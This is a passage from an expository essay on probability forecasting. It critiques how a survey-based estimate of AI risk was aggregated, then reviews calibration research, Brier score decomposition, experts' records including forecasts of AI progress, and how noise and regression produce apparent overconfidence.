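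Critics replied that the fair price for a bet is the ordinary mean, which was 9.7 percent in the simulation. They have a strong case, because the risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the runs. If the simulation represents the possibilities correctly, those runs alone make the overall probability at least about 2.7 percent (0.076 × 0.35), which is more than 1.6 percent.

The simulation's mean also shows that the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent depends on how Bates averaged the answers, not on taking uncertainty into account. The simulation drew the answer to each step independently, so its mean should equal the product of the mean answers. Bates calculated that product as 9.74 percent, compared with 9.65 percent in the simulation.

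Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. It works well there because they wanted to know the probability that the number of alien civilisations is zero. If a coin flip decides between 10 billion civilisations and none, the average is 5 billion, but there is still an even chance of none. A risk, however, is already a probability, so a coin flip between a 3 percent risk and a 33 percent risk is an 18 percent risk.

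Another criticism is that drawing each step from a different person assumes independent errors. People who are pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. Bates tested this by multiplying each person's own six answers:

| Source of the six answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A random person for each step | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| The same person for every step | 17.3% | 2.3% |

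Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, as we would expect if each person's errors are partly shared across the steps. Some of the correlation may instead reflect real links between the steps, but mixing answers from different people loses that information too.

Taking the geometric mean of odds, which means averaging log-odds, can still be a good way to combine forecasts, as with the experts who judged the same event. But here the result depends heavily on the order of the calculation. Combining people's answers to each step and then multiplying gives 18.7 percent, while multiplying each person's answers and then combining the products gives 2.3 percent. An analyst who uses this method needs a reason for the order they choose. None of these figures measures the risk itself, since they all rest on what 42 forum readers thought in 2022.

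Bates defends the distribution on other grounds, with the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. If a bad electrician did the work, the risk of fire is 50 percent a year; otherwise it is 1 percent. An owner who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, but one who knows about the two possibilities would first find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying.

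That is a good reason to care about the spread, but it applies only when there is a fact the owner can discover. The same 10 percent risk can be described as an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or as a one-in-ten chance of certain disaster, depending on which facts the analyst uses to divide up the possibilities. The spread in Bates's simulation comes from disagreement between respondents. Bates recommends research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI, because answers to that question best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones. The research would be valuable if evidence could settle the disagreement before anyone has to act, but we can't learn from a survey whether it could.

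## How well calibrated are expert forecasters?

A survey of opinions can't show whether the opinions match the world. To find out, an analyst has to wait for the events and compare them with the forecasts, usually by drawing a calibration curve. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, describe the steps:

- Collect many stated probabilities for events whose outcomes the analyst will learn.
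- Sort them into groups, such as all the answers from 0.60 to 0.69.
- For each group, work out the share of the events that happened.
- Plot that share against the group's average stated probability.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high, like those of the meteorologist who said 2/3 when it rained on half the days. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, 25 percent of the events they call 10 percent likely might happen, and only 75 percent of the events they call 90 percent likely.

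Psychologists often use a simpler format, in which people choose between two answers and say how sure they are of their choice. The probabilities then run from 0.5 to 1, and any point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence.

### How many forecasts does a curve need?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.7 on 20 occasions. The share of events that happen has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.10, so anything from 10 to 18 events out of 20 would be unremarkable. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 takes 84 forecasts of 0.7, and reducing it to 0.03 takes 233. A calibration curve with ten points, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, needs nearly 1,900 forecasts.

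Few experts make enough forecasts to measure their calibration individually, so researchers often pool the answers of many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this can mislead when many people answer the same few questions. In one of their examples, people are asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a thousand people confidently say Ireland, they will look badly overconfident, but all their answers are checked against a single outcome, and the researcher may have picked a question that fools people.

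### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with two other things. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Let d be the share of all events that happened. For each group of identical forecasts, let f be the stated probability, h the share of the group's events that happened, and w the group's share of all the forecasts. Then

average Brier score = d(1 − d) + Σw(f − h)² − Σw(h − d)².

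The term d(1 − d) measures how uncertain the events are, and the forecaster can't change it. The next term measures miscalibration. The last term, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The formula subtracts resolution because higher resolution is better.

Take a town where it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster says 0.2 on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and 0.8 on the other 40, of which 24 are wet. The three terms are

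- uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210
- miscalibration: 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.022
- resolution: 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.060

and the score is 0.210 + 0.022 − 0.060 = 0.172. A listener who knows this record can read the forecaster's 0.2 as 0.1 and the 0.8 as 0.6, which removes the miscalibration and lowers the score to 0.150. No relabelling of this kind can improve the resolution, because the forecaster never distinguishes between one 0.8 day and another.

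With few forecasts, the miscalibration term is unreliable. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes 100 forecasts, ten at each of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Chance alone gives this person a miscalibration term of about 0.017 on average, almost as high as that of the forecaster in the example, whose probabilities really were off by 0.1 and 0.2.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare experts who judge different cases. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two diagnosticians, of whom only the one with the worse Brier score beats the base rate. The first scores 0.13 (lower is better), but only 10 percent of that diagnostician's patients have the disease, so forecasting 0.1 every time would have scored 0.09. The second scores 0.23 with patients of whom 45 percent have the disease, and forecasting 0.45 every time would have scored 0.2475.

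Yates thinks researchers pay too much attention to calibration and too little to resolution. Decker (2026) makes the same complaint in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, using sports as an example. A market that gives one team in each game a 100 percent chance of winning, and is wrong 1 percent of the time, has a calibration error of 0.0001 on Murphy's measure and a Brier score of 0.01. A market that gives every team a 50 percent chance can be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, which is worse.

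Yates also found in a forecasting study that people tended to say 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event. How much they felt they knew was only very weakly related to how accurate they were. So a stated 0.5 may mean "I don't know" rather than a considered judgement that the chances are even.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have the longest record. In 1906 Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions, each with a number for his confidence. Of the predictions he marked "almost certain", 98.5 percent came true, compared with 93.8 percent of those with normal confidence and 78.7 percent of those he marked "doubtful". His ratings had some resolution, but his doubtful predictions came true much more often than the word suggests.

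Later forecasters gave probabilities, and at first these were often too high. In a 1951 study, eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and at most probability levels it rained less often than they predicted. A later study of 7,188 forecasts in Montana and Seattle found the same bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters were protecting themselves, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

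By the late 1960s the bias had largely disappeared. The United States Weather Bureau collected forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968, and in one quarter of the data each curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The average gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain was 0.03 for the period immediately after the forecast and 0.05 for the most distant of three periods. Murphy credited the improvement to experience with probabilities and to the use of real forecasts, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

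How well calibrated forecasters appear can depend on how the event is defined. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,100 rain forecasts for periods of six or twelve hours, but nobody was sure whether they had meant to count a "trace" of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces count as rain, but too high if they don't. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces don't count, but too low if they do. An analyst who had only one of these four curves might have proposed a psychological explanation for errors that really came from the definition of "rain".

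### Other professions

Doctors have done much worse on some tasks. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported on physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough. When the physicians put the chance near 90 percent, fewer than a quarter of the patients had it. Doctors have reason to overestimate the risk, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But a probability adjusted for the consequences of a mistake doesn't cleanly measure what the doctor believes.

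Clinical psychologists were overconfident too, though less so. In 1962 Stuart Oskamp showed 200 personality test profiles to 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinicians. Half the profiles came from psychiatric patients and half from men in hospital for purely medical reasons, and the judges had to say which group each profile came from. The undergraduates were right 70 percent of the time and gave their answers an average probability of 0.78. All three groups were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easiest profiles, where they were right 87 percent of the time and gave an average probability of 0.83.

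Other researchers have found this pattern in different tasks. For example, listeners identifying words through noise were overconfident about the hard words and underconfident about the easy ones. People's confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so a profession can look over- or underconfident depending on how hard the researcher's questions are. Random noise in the answers can produce the same pattern.

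Expert bridge players are among the well-calibrated forecasters. In the 1980s, Gideon Keren asked tournament players for the probability that the final contract in a hand would succeed. The top players were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

Political experts have a poor reputation as forecasters, largely because of Philip Tetlock's research. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Simple rules that projected recent trends predicted better than the experts.

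Yet intelligence analysts, who answer similar questions, were well calibrated in David Mandel and Alan Barnes's 2014 analysis of about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Where the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. By contrast, in a 1973 experiment, 40 military students at the American Defense Intelligence School were substantially overconfident on general knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation, whether they answered in probabilities or in odds. The analysts were working in their own field and had to defend their reports against criticism from colleagues. Their questions may also have been easier, which by itself tends to turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

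The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited the volunteers and superforecasters who made the 888,328 forecasts in the rounding test discussed earlier. That test was a test of resolution. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most, so their fine distinctions carried information that a calibration curve grouping forecasts into wide probability ranges would have hidden.

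### What do the good cases have in common?

Feedback is the usual explanation for why some experts are better calibrated than others. A weather forecaster makes much the same forecast every day and knows by the next day whether it rained. A bridge player learns the result of a hand within minutes. But a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, and a political expert who predicts that a regime will last ten years may have forgotten the forecast by the time it can be checked.

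The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the professions differ in many ways. The Canadian analysts were well calibrated even though they got slow feedback, if any, while the early rain forecasters were biased despite getting feedback every day. The rain forecasters had little reason to correct an error that nobody complained about, so perhaps feedback helps only people who want their probabilities to be right.

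Forecasters can be well calibrated even when their incentives aren't mainly financial. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) examined about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, those on Manifold use play money, and Metaculus rewards its forecasters mainly with reputation. The researchers found that the forecasts were "overall highly calibrated" (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*), and they saw this pattern on all four platforms and in many of the twelve subject areas.

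Good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the probabilities in the same study were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Readers should therefore lower a 30 percent forecast of war from one of these platforms a little, even though 30 percent is about right for the average question.

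These are also forecasts by crowds, so we can learn little from them about how well calibrated the individuals are. Traders who are too confident in opposite directions can produce a well-calibrated price. And as we saw in combining experts, the average forecast of several well-calibrated people who know different things is not extreme enough.

### Ranges that are too narrow

When experts give a range for a quantity instead of a probability for an event, their calibration depends on how often their ranges contain the true value. If an expert gives many ranges and is 98 percent sure of each, about 98 percent of them should contain the true value.

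Expert forecasters are rarely well calibrated. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, business students gave 98 percent ranges for quantities they could have looked up, and only a little more than half of the ranges held the true value. Lichtenstein and colleagues call ranges that are too narrow a "nearly universal bias". Across the studies they reviewed, between 20 and 50 percent of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent.

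We can use these failure rates to estimate how much too narrow the ranges are. If errors follow a bell curve, a 98 percent range should extend 2.33 standard deviations either side of the best guess. A range that contains the truth only 80 percent of the time extends 1.28 standard deviations, so it is 55 percent as wide as it should be. One that contains the truth half the time is 29 percent as wide as it should be. An analyst who treats these as true 98 percent ranges will underestimate the variance of the expert's errors by a factor of 3 to 12.

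Financial executives are no better calibrated than students. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers to forecast the American stock market's return over the next year, and collected more than 13,000 forecasts. The executives' 80 percent ranges contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time, so the ranges were little more than a third as wide as they should have been. But the forecasts covered only about ten years of returns, including the 2008 crash. The result therefore rests on far fewer than 13,000 independent outcomes, and the same executives would have looked better calibrated in a calmer decade.

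Roger Cooke's collection of studies is useful because its experts answered questions in their own fields. As mentioned earlier, the best expert's calibration score in a typical study was 890,000 times the worst expert's. No score can exceed 1, so the worst expert scored at most about one in a million. A calibrated expert would almost never do so badly by chance. But the best experts in many panels were well calibrated, so ranges that are too narrow are common among experts but not inevitable.

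In 2004, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when, instead of asking people to produce a range, they supplied one and asked for the probability that it contained the true value. The chips and bins method works this way, since the analyst chooses the bins.

In an older, less encouraging weather study, two forecasters gave their median for the next day's high temperature, then the probability that the actual high would fall in an interval 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide around it. In 241 judgements, their probabilities were too high across the whole range they used. Unlike Winman's subjects, they judged intervals centred on their own best guesses. Anyone who trusts a best guess too much will also trust an interval built around it too much, so the analyst should probably choose the intervals without first asking for a best guess.

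Overconfidence about ranges may also be less persistent than it seems. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention other data in which weather forecasters' temperature ranges were not too narrow, and a few studies in which people improved with practice.

### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have recently had an unusually clear test. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

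| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

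Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Tetlock's experts had lost to the same kind of rule decades earlier. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

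The institute's expert panel on AI, whose changing forecasts were one of the earlier tests of noise, began in 2025 and so had the benefit of knowing about these surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by the panel and others with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd joined the panel himself and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members:

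| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

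Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

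Most forecasters were right about one thing, that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

Some groups came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were slightly too high on one software test (88 percent against 81) and too low on a test of hacking skills (62 against 82). They expected the combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

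Most of these people had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. It isn't surprising that people with that outlook did well in a year of fast progress. Forecasts could still be too bullish. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

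### Misses in the same direction

Independent noise can't explain the superforecasters' misses on AI, because most of it would have cancelled out across dozens of people. Independent errors on different questions are also unlikely to all be in the same direction. If each of ten forecasts is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all ten are too low is 1 in 1,024.

The forecasters must have shared an error that affected many questions at once. Todd describes a likely source. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and Todd's own forecasts were often about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low.

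A well-calibrated forecaster can still be wrong on many related questions at once. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 10 percent chance and bases twenty forecasts on that. If progress turns out to be fast, nearly all twenty will miss. Because they share one assumption, these misses are little more evidence of bad calibration than a single miss would be, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should be surprised like this on one such topic in ten.

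The tournament's four results on AI show how much this matters. If the outcomes were independent, someone who held the superforecasters' probabilities would have expected all four to happen with a probability of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or 1 in 32,000. If they all depended on the same cause, the probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, 0.023, or 1 in 43. For the experts in the field, the two figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. Even the more generous figure counts against the superforecasters, but a 1 in 12 surprise is something that well-calibrated experts have to expect now and then.

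The formula for shared errors from the energy example also applies here. If errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.8, ten questions provide only as much information about a forecaster's bias as 1.2 independent ones. A calibration curve built from hundreds of questions about AI may therefore look precise even though it reflects only a few independent surprises. To judge the forecasters, we need largely unrelated topics. The tournament had two, AI and green technology, and the forecasters erred in opposite directions on them.

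### Rare and distant events

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems on the platform Metaculus, using ordinary forecasting questions. The professionals won by a quarter of a point per question, far too little to be significant, after winning by 20 points a year earlier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the open problem as how quickly the AI systems' success fades on less ordinary questions, such as what will happen if a certain party wins an election. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, because their records come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years and concern events that are not especially rare.

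Even a perfect record on rare events is weak evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 independent disasters, and none happens. The chance of that is 37 percent if the true probability of each disaster is 1 percent, 90 percent if it is 0.1 percent, and 5 percent if it is 3 percent. So 100 forecasts can barely distinguish a forecaster who is right from one who is wrong by a factor of three, or even ten. The paediatric cardiologists gave a probability of 0 to events that sometimes happened, and this could be detected only because there were 3,210 such events to check.

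Calibration can't be measured for forecasts of human extinction, because that would take many such events and nobody would be left to score even one. The tournament's designers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views about long-term risk to trust, but it didn't. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others.

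Waiting for the tournament's questions to resolve will help a little in judging whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

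Analysts can learn about calibration before outcomes are known by looking at how forecasts change. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year ought to raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions shouldn't follow a predictable direction. If a panel's forecasts keep moving the same way for many rounds, the panel is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to match human workers moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A single piece of surprising news could have justified that large revision, but several more in the same direction would be harder to justify.

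## Can random noise look like overconfidence?

A forecaster with perfectly calibrated beliefs can still look overconfident if they sometimes state the wrong number. Suppose the forecaster's belief is 0.8 for each of 500 events and 0.2 for each of another 500, and that 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second happen. In one answer out of ten, the forecaster states the other value.

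| Underlying belief | Says 0.8 | Says 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 450 events | 50 events |
| 0.2 | 50 events | 450 events |

Of the 500 events the forecaster calls 80 percent likely, 450 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 370 happen, or 74 percent. Of those the forecaster calls 20 percent likely, 26 percent happen, so the calibration curve shows overconfidence.

But we can also sort the events by what the forecaster believes. When the belief is 0.8, 80 percent of the events happen, but the average answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the same forecaster looks too cautious.

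### Regression to the mean

Both results come from regression to the mean. The children of very tall parents are, on average, tall but shorter than their parents. The parents of very tall children are also shorter than their children on average. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, whichever one we start from.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to explain a conflict between two kinds of research. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions usually started from the objective probability and found that people's answers were too cautious. Calibration researchers started from the answers, checked how often people were right, and usually found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the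 same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both patterns with a model in which a stated probability is a true judgement plus random error.

Random noise can make an expert's answers more cautious than their beliefs on average, yet still make the expert look overconfident, even if nobody swaps 0.8 for 0.2. If a belief of 0.8 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the average answer is 0.77, because errors in log-odds don't cancel out on the probability scale. If the errors instead average zero on the probability scale, the average answer equals the belief and the caution disappears, but the apparent overconfidence remains. For calibrated beliefs, the slope of the best straight line through the calibration data then equals the retest correlation. With an average answer of 0.5, events given a probability of 0.9 happen about 84 percent of the time if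 the correlation is 0.84, and about 64 percent of the time if it is 0.36.

The pull is towards the forecaster's average belief, which needn't be near one half. Suppose a doctor's calibrated belief is 0.1 for 900 patients and 0.8 for 100, and one answer in ten is again swapped. The doctor then says 0.8 for 90 patients in each group, and 81 of these 180 patients, or 45 percent, have the disease. So when most patients are healthy, modest noise can make a doctor's high probabilities look far too high. Such noise may explain part of the poor record of the physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia.

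A listener who hears one forecast can correct it without knowing whether noise or bad judgement made it look overconfident. In the opening example, 0.74 is the right probability after hearing 0.8 in either case. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If it is noise, asking again and averaging the answers will help, while teaching the forecaster to hold more moderate beliefs will do harm.

The cause also affects how to read an average. If the forecaster could answer the same question many times without remembering earlier answers, and the answers averaged 0.74, the underlying belief would be 0.8. An analyst should therefore move a single noisy answer towards the middle, but may have to move an average of many answers away from the middle.

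### Is any overconfidence left?

Several psychologists resisted the idea that noise explains overconfidence away. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, defended the finding against psychological and methodological criticism. Harvey (1997) complained that people who call overconfidence a regression effect use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

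Lyle Brenner replied to the 1994 paper in 2000, arguing that not all overconfidence is a statistical artefact. He objected to dividing overconfidence into a true part and an artificial part, because the division depends on a "true judgement" that the model leaves ambiguous. This is a form of Winkler's objection to the underlying belief. If people construct a new opinion each time someone asks, those who give an extreme answer may be honestly reporting what they think at that moment, in which case their overconfidence is real, even if temporary.

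An analyst who defines a person's belief as their average answer can measure how much of the apparent overconfidence is not due to noise. One way is to ask every question twice, group the events by the first answer, and compare how often the events in each group happen with the average of the second answers. If the errors are independent and average zero, the errors that made the first answers extreme don't carry over to the second. Suppose 70 percent of the events given 0.9 the first time happen, and the second answers for those events average 0.8. Noise then accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 10 are real overconfidence. If people remember their first answers, this method will overestimate the real overconfidence.

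David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and Wing Tung Au published a more elaborate correction for random error in 1997. Budescu and Wallsten had written the 1994 paper with Erev, but the 1997 study, like several others from those years, still reported overconfidence on difficult questions.

### Hard and easy questions

Difficult questions are a poor test, though, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Oskamp found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, among people judging personality tests. Researchers usually study it with two-answer general knowledge questions, so confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. They subtract the share of correct answers from average confidence, and the difference typically changes from positive to negative as accuracy rises past about 75 percent.

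*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that the hard-easy effect is mostly an artefact. One cause is that the confidence scale stops at 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone knows they are guessing on every hard question, so they should always report 0.5. Any error has to be upwards. If they say 0.7 on one question in five, their average confidence is 0.54 and they look overconfident. On easy questions where they are certain and right, any error has to be downwards. If they say 0.8 on one question in five, their average is 0.96 and they look underconfident.

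Another cause is that the share of correct answers is used twice, once to measure difficulty and once to subtract from confidence. Suppose four groups all have an average confidence of 75 percent and would get 75 percent right in the long run. By luck, two groups get 80 percent right on a test and two get 70 percent. The lucky groups seem to have had easy questions and to be underconfident by 5 points, while the unlucky groups seem to have had hard questions and to be overconfident by 5 points. Luck alone produces this hard-easy effect, since each group's average confidence matches its long-run accuracy.

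To remove the second artefact, Juslin and colleagues used a method that Joshua Klayman and others published in 1999. They split the questions in half, measured difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, and swapped the halves. To correct for the ends of the scale, they estimated the noise in people's answers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.14, and subtracted the hard-easy effect that this noise alone would cause. The table shows the results for 17 data sets from their laboratory. A slope of −0.63 means that overconfidence falls by 6.3 percentage points when the share of correct answers rises by 10 percentage points.

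| Correction | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| Double use of the share correct | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

After both corrections, the fitted line shows 3 points of overconfidence when people get half the questions right and 6 points of underconfidence when they get them all right. The remaining slope isn't statistically significant, but its margin of error is 0.27 either way, so the data are also consistent with a real effect more than half the original size. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because each correction adds assumptions.

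Juslin and colleagues also tested an explanation for overconfidence that doesn't involve noise. Someone who assumes that the more famous of two cities is larger will usually be right, but quiz writers favor the exceptions. If people are used to ordinary cases, such questions will make them look overconfident. The researchers compared 95 data sets whose questions were chosen in the usual way with 35 whose questions were drawn at random from a defined group, such as all large German cities.

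| | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

Critics had argued that random questions seem to eliminate overconfidence only because they are easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared chosen and random sets of hard questions, matched so that people got 65 percent right on each. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 points on the random ones. The choice of questions matters, but it doesn't explain the remaining 5 points, some of which may come from noise at the ends of the scale.

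None of this rules out overconfidence in expert forecasters, because the review left out questions on which people had professional experience. It also covers only questions with two answers. Juslin and colleagues report that when people give ranges, most of the extra overconfidence comes from how noise interacts with that format, but that a modest real bias remains because people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it.

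Regression can also make people misjudge their own performance. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they do the reverse. Suppose people expect a typical quiz score of 70 percent, but everyone scores 50 on a hard quiz. Each person may guess 55 for themselves and 60 for everyone else, staying closer to 70 for others because they know less about others' scores. They would then be overconfident about their own score but too modest about how it compares with other people's.

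### Misread memories

Much of the noise seems to arise while people are thinking, rather than when they turn a settled belief into a number. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people chose between the same two gambles more than once. People reversed about 25 percent of their choices when the gambles had similar average payoffs, but only 2 to 5 percent when one gamble was plainly better. If the reversals came only from pressing the wrong button, they would be equally common in both cases.

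Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that noise in memory causes many of the errors that psychologists had blamed on faulty rules of thumb. In their model, a person judges the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the wet ones, but misreads each day with probability d. If the true share of wet days in memory is p, the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

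With d = 0.1, a share of 0.8 gives an average estimate of 0.74, by the same arithmetic as in the opening example, and a share of 0.02 gives 0.116. When the share is low, there are more dry days to misread as wet than wet days to misread as dry, so symmetrical errors raise the estimate.

The formula also explains why people's probabilities for the parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole. If n mutually exclusive events make up a larger one, the sum of their estimates exceeds the estimate for the larger event by (n − 1)d on average. In the earlier example, an engineer gave a dam a 0.30 chance of failing but gave four causes of failure a total of 0.45. A misreading rate of 0.05 would produce that gap. For an event and its complement, the errors cancel and the average sum is exactly 1.

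Costello and Watts looked for other combinations in which the errors should cancel. For any events A and B, the laws of probability require

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Two estimates enter with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so d drops out. For example, if the four shares are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 and d is 0.1, the average estimates are 0.50, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.58. All but the first are biased, yet the total is still zero. By contrast,

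P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

should average d instead of zero, because it has one more plus than minus.

In the first test, 83 people judged how likely 12 pairs of Irish weather events were, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts in 49 percent of cases, yet the four-part sum averaged only 0.66 points. It is hard to see why the errors from several unrelated rules of thumb would nearly cancel out.

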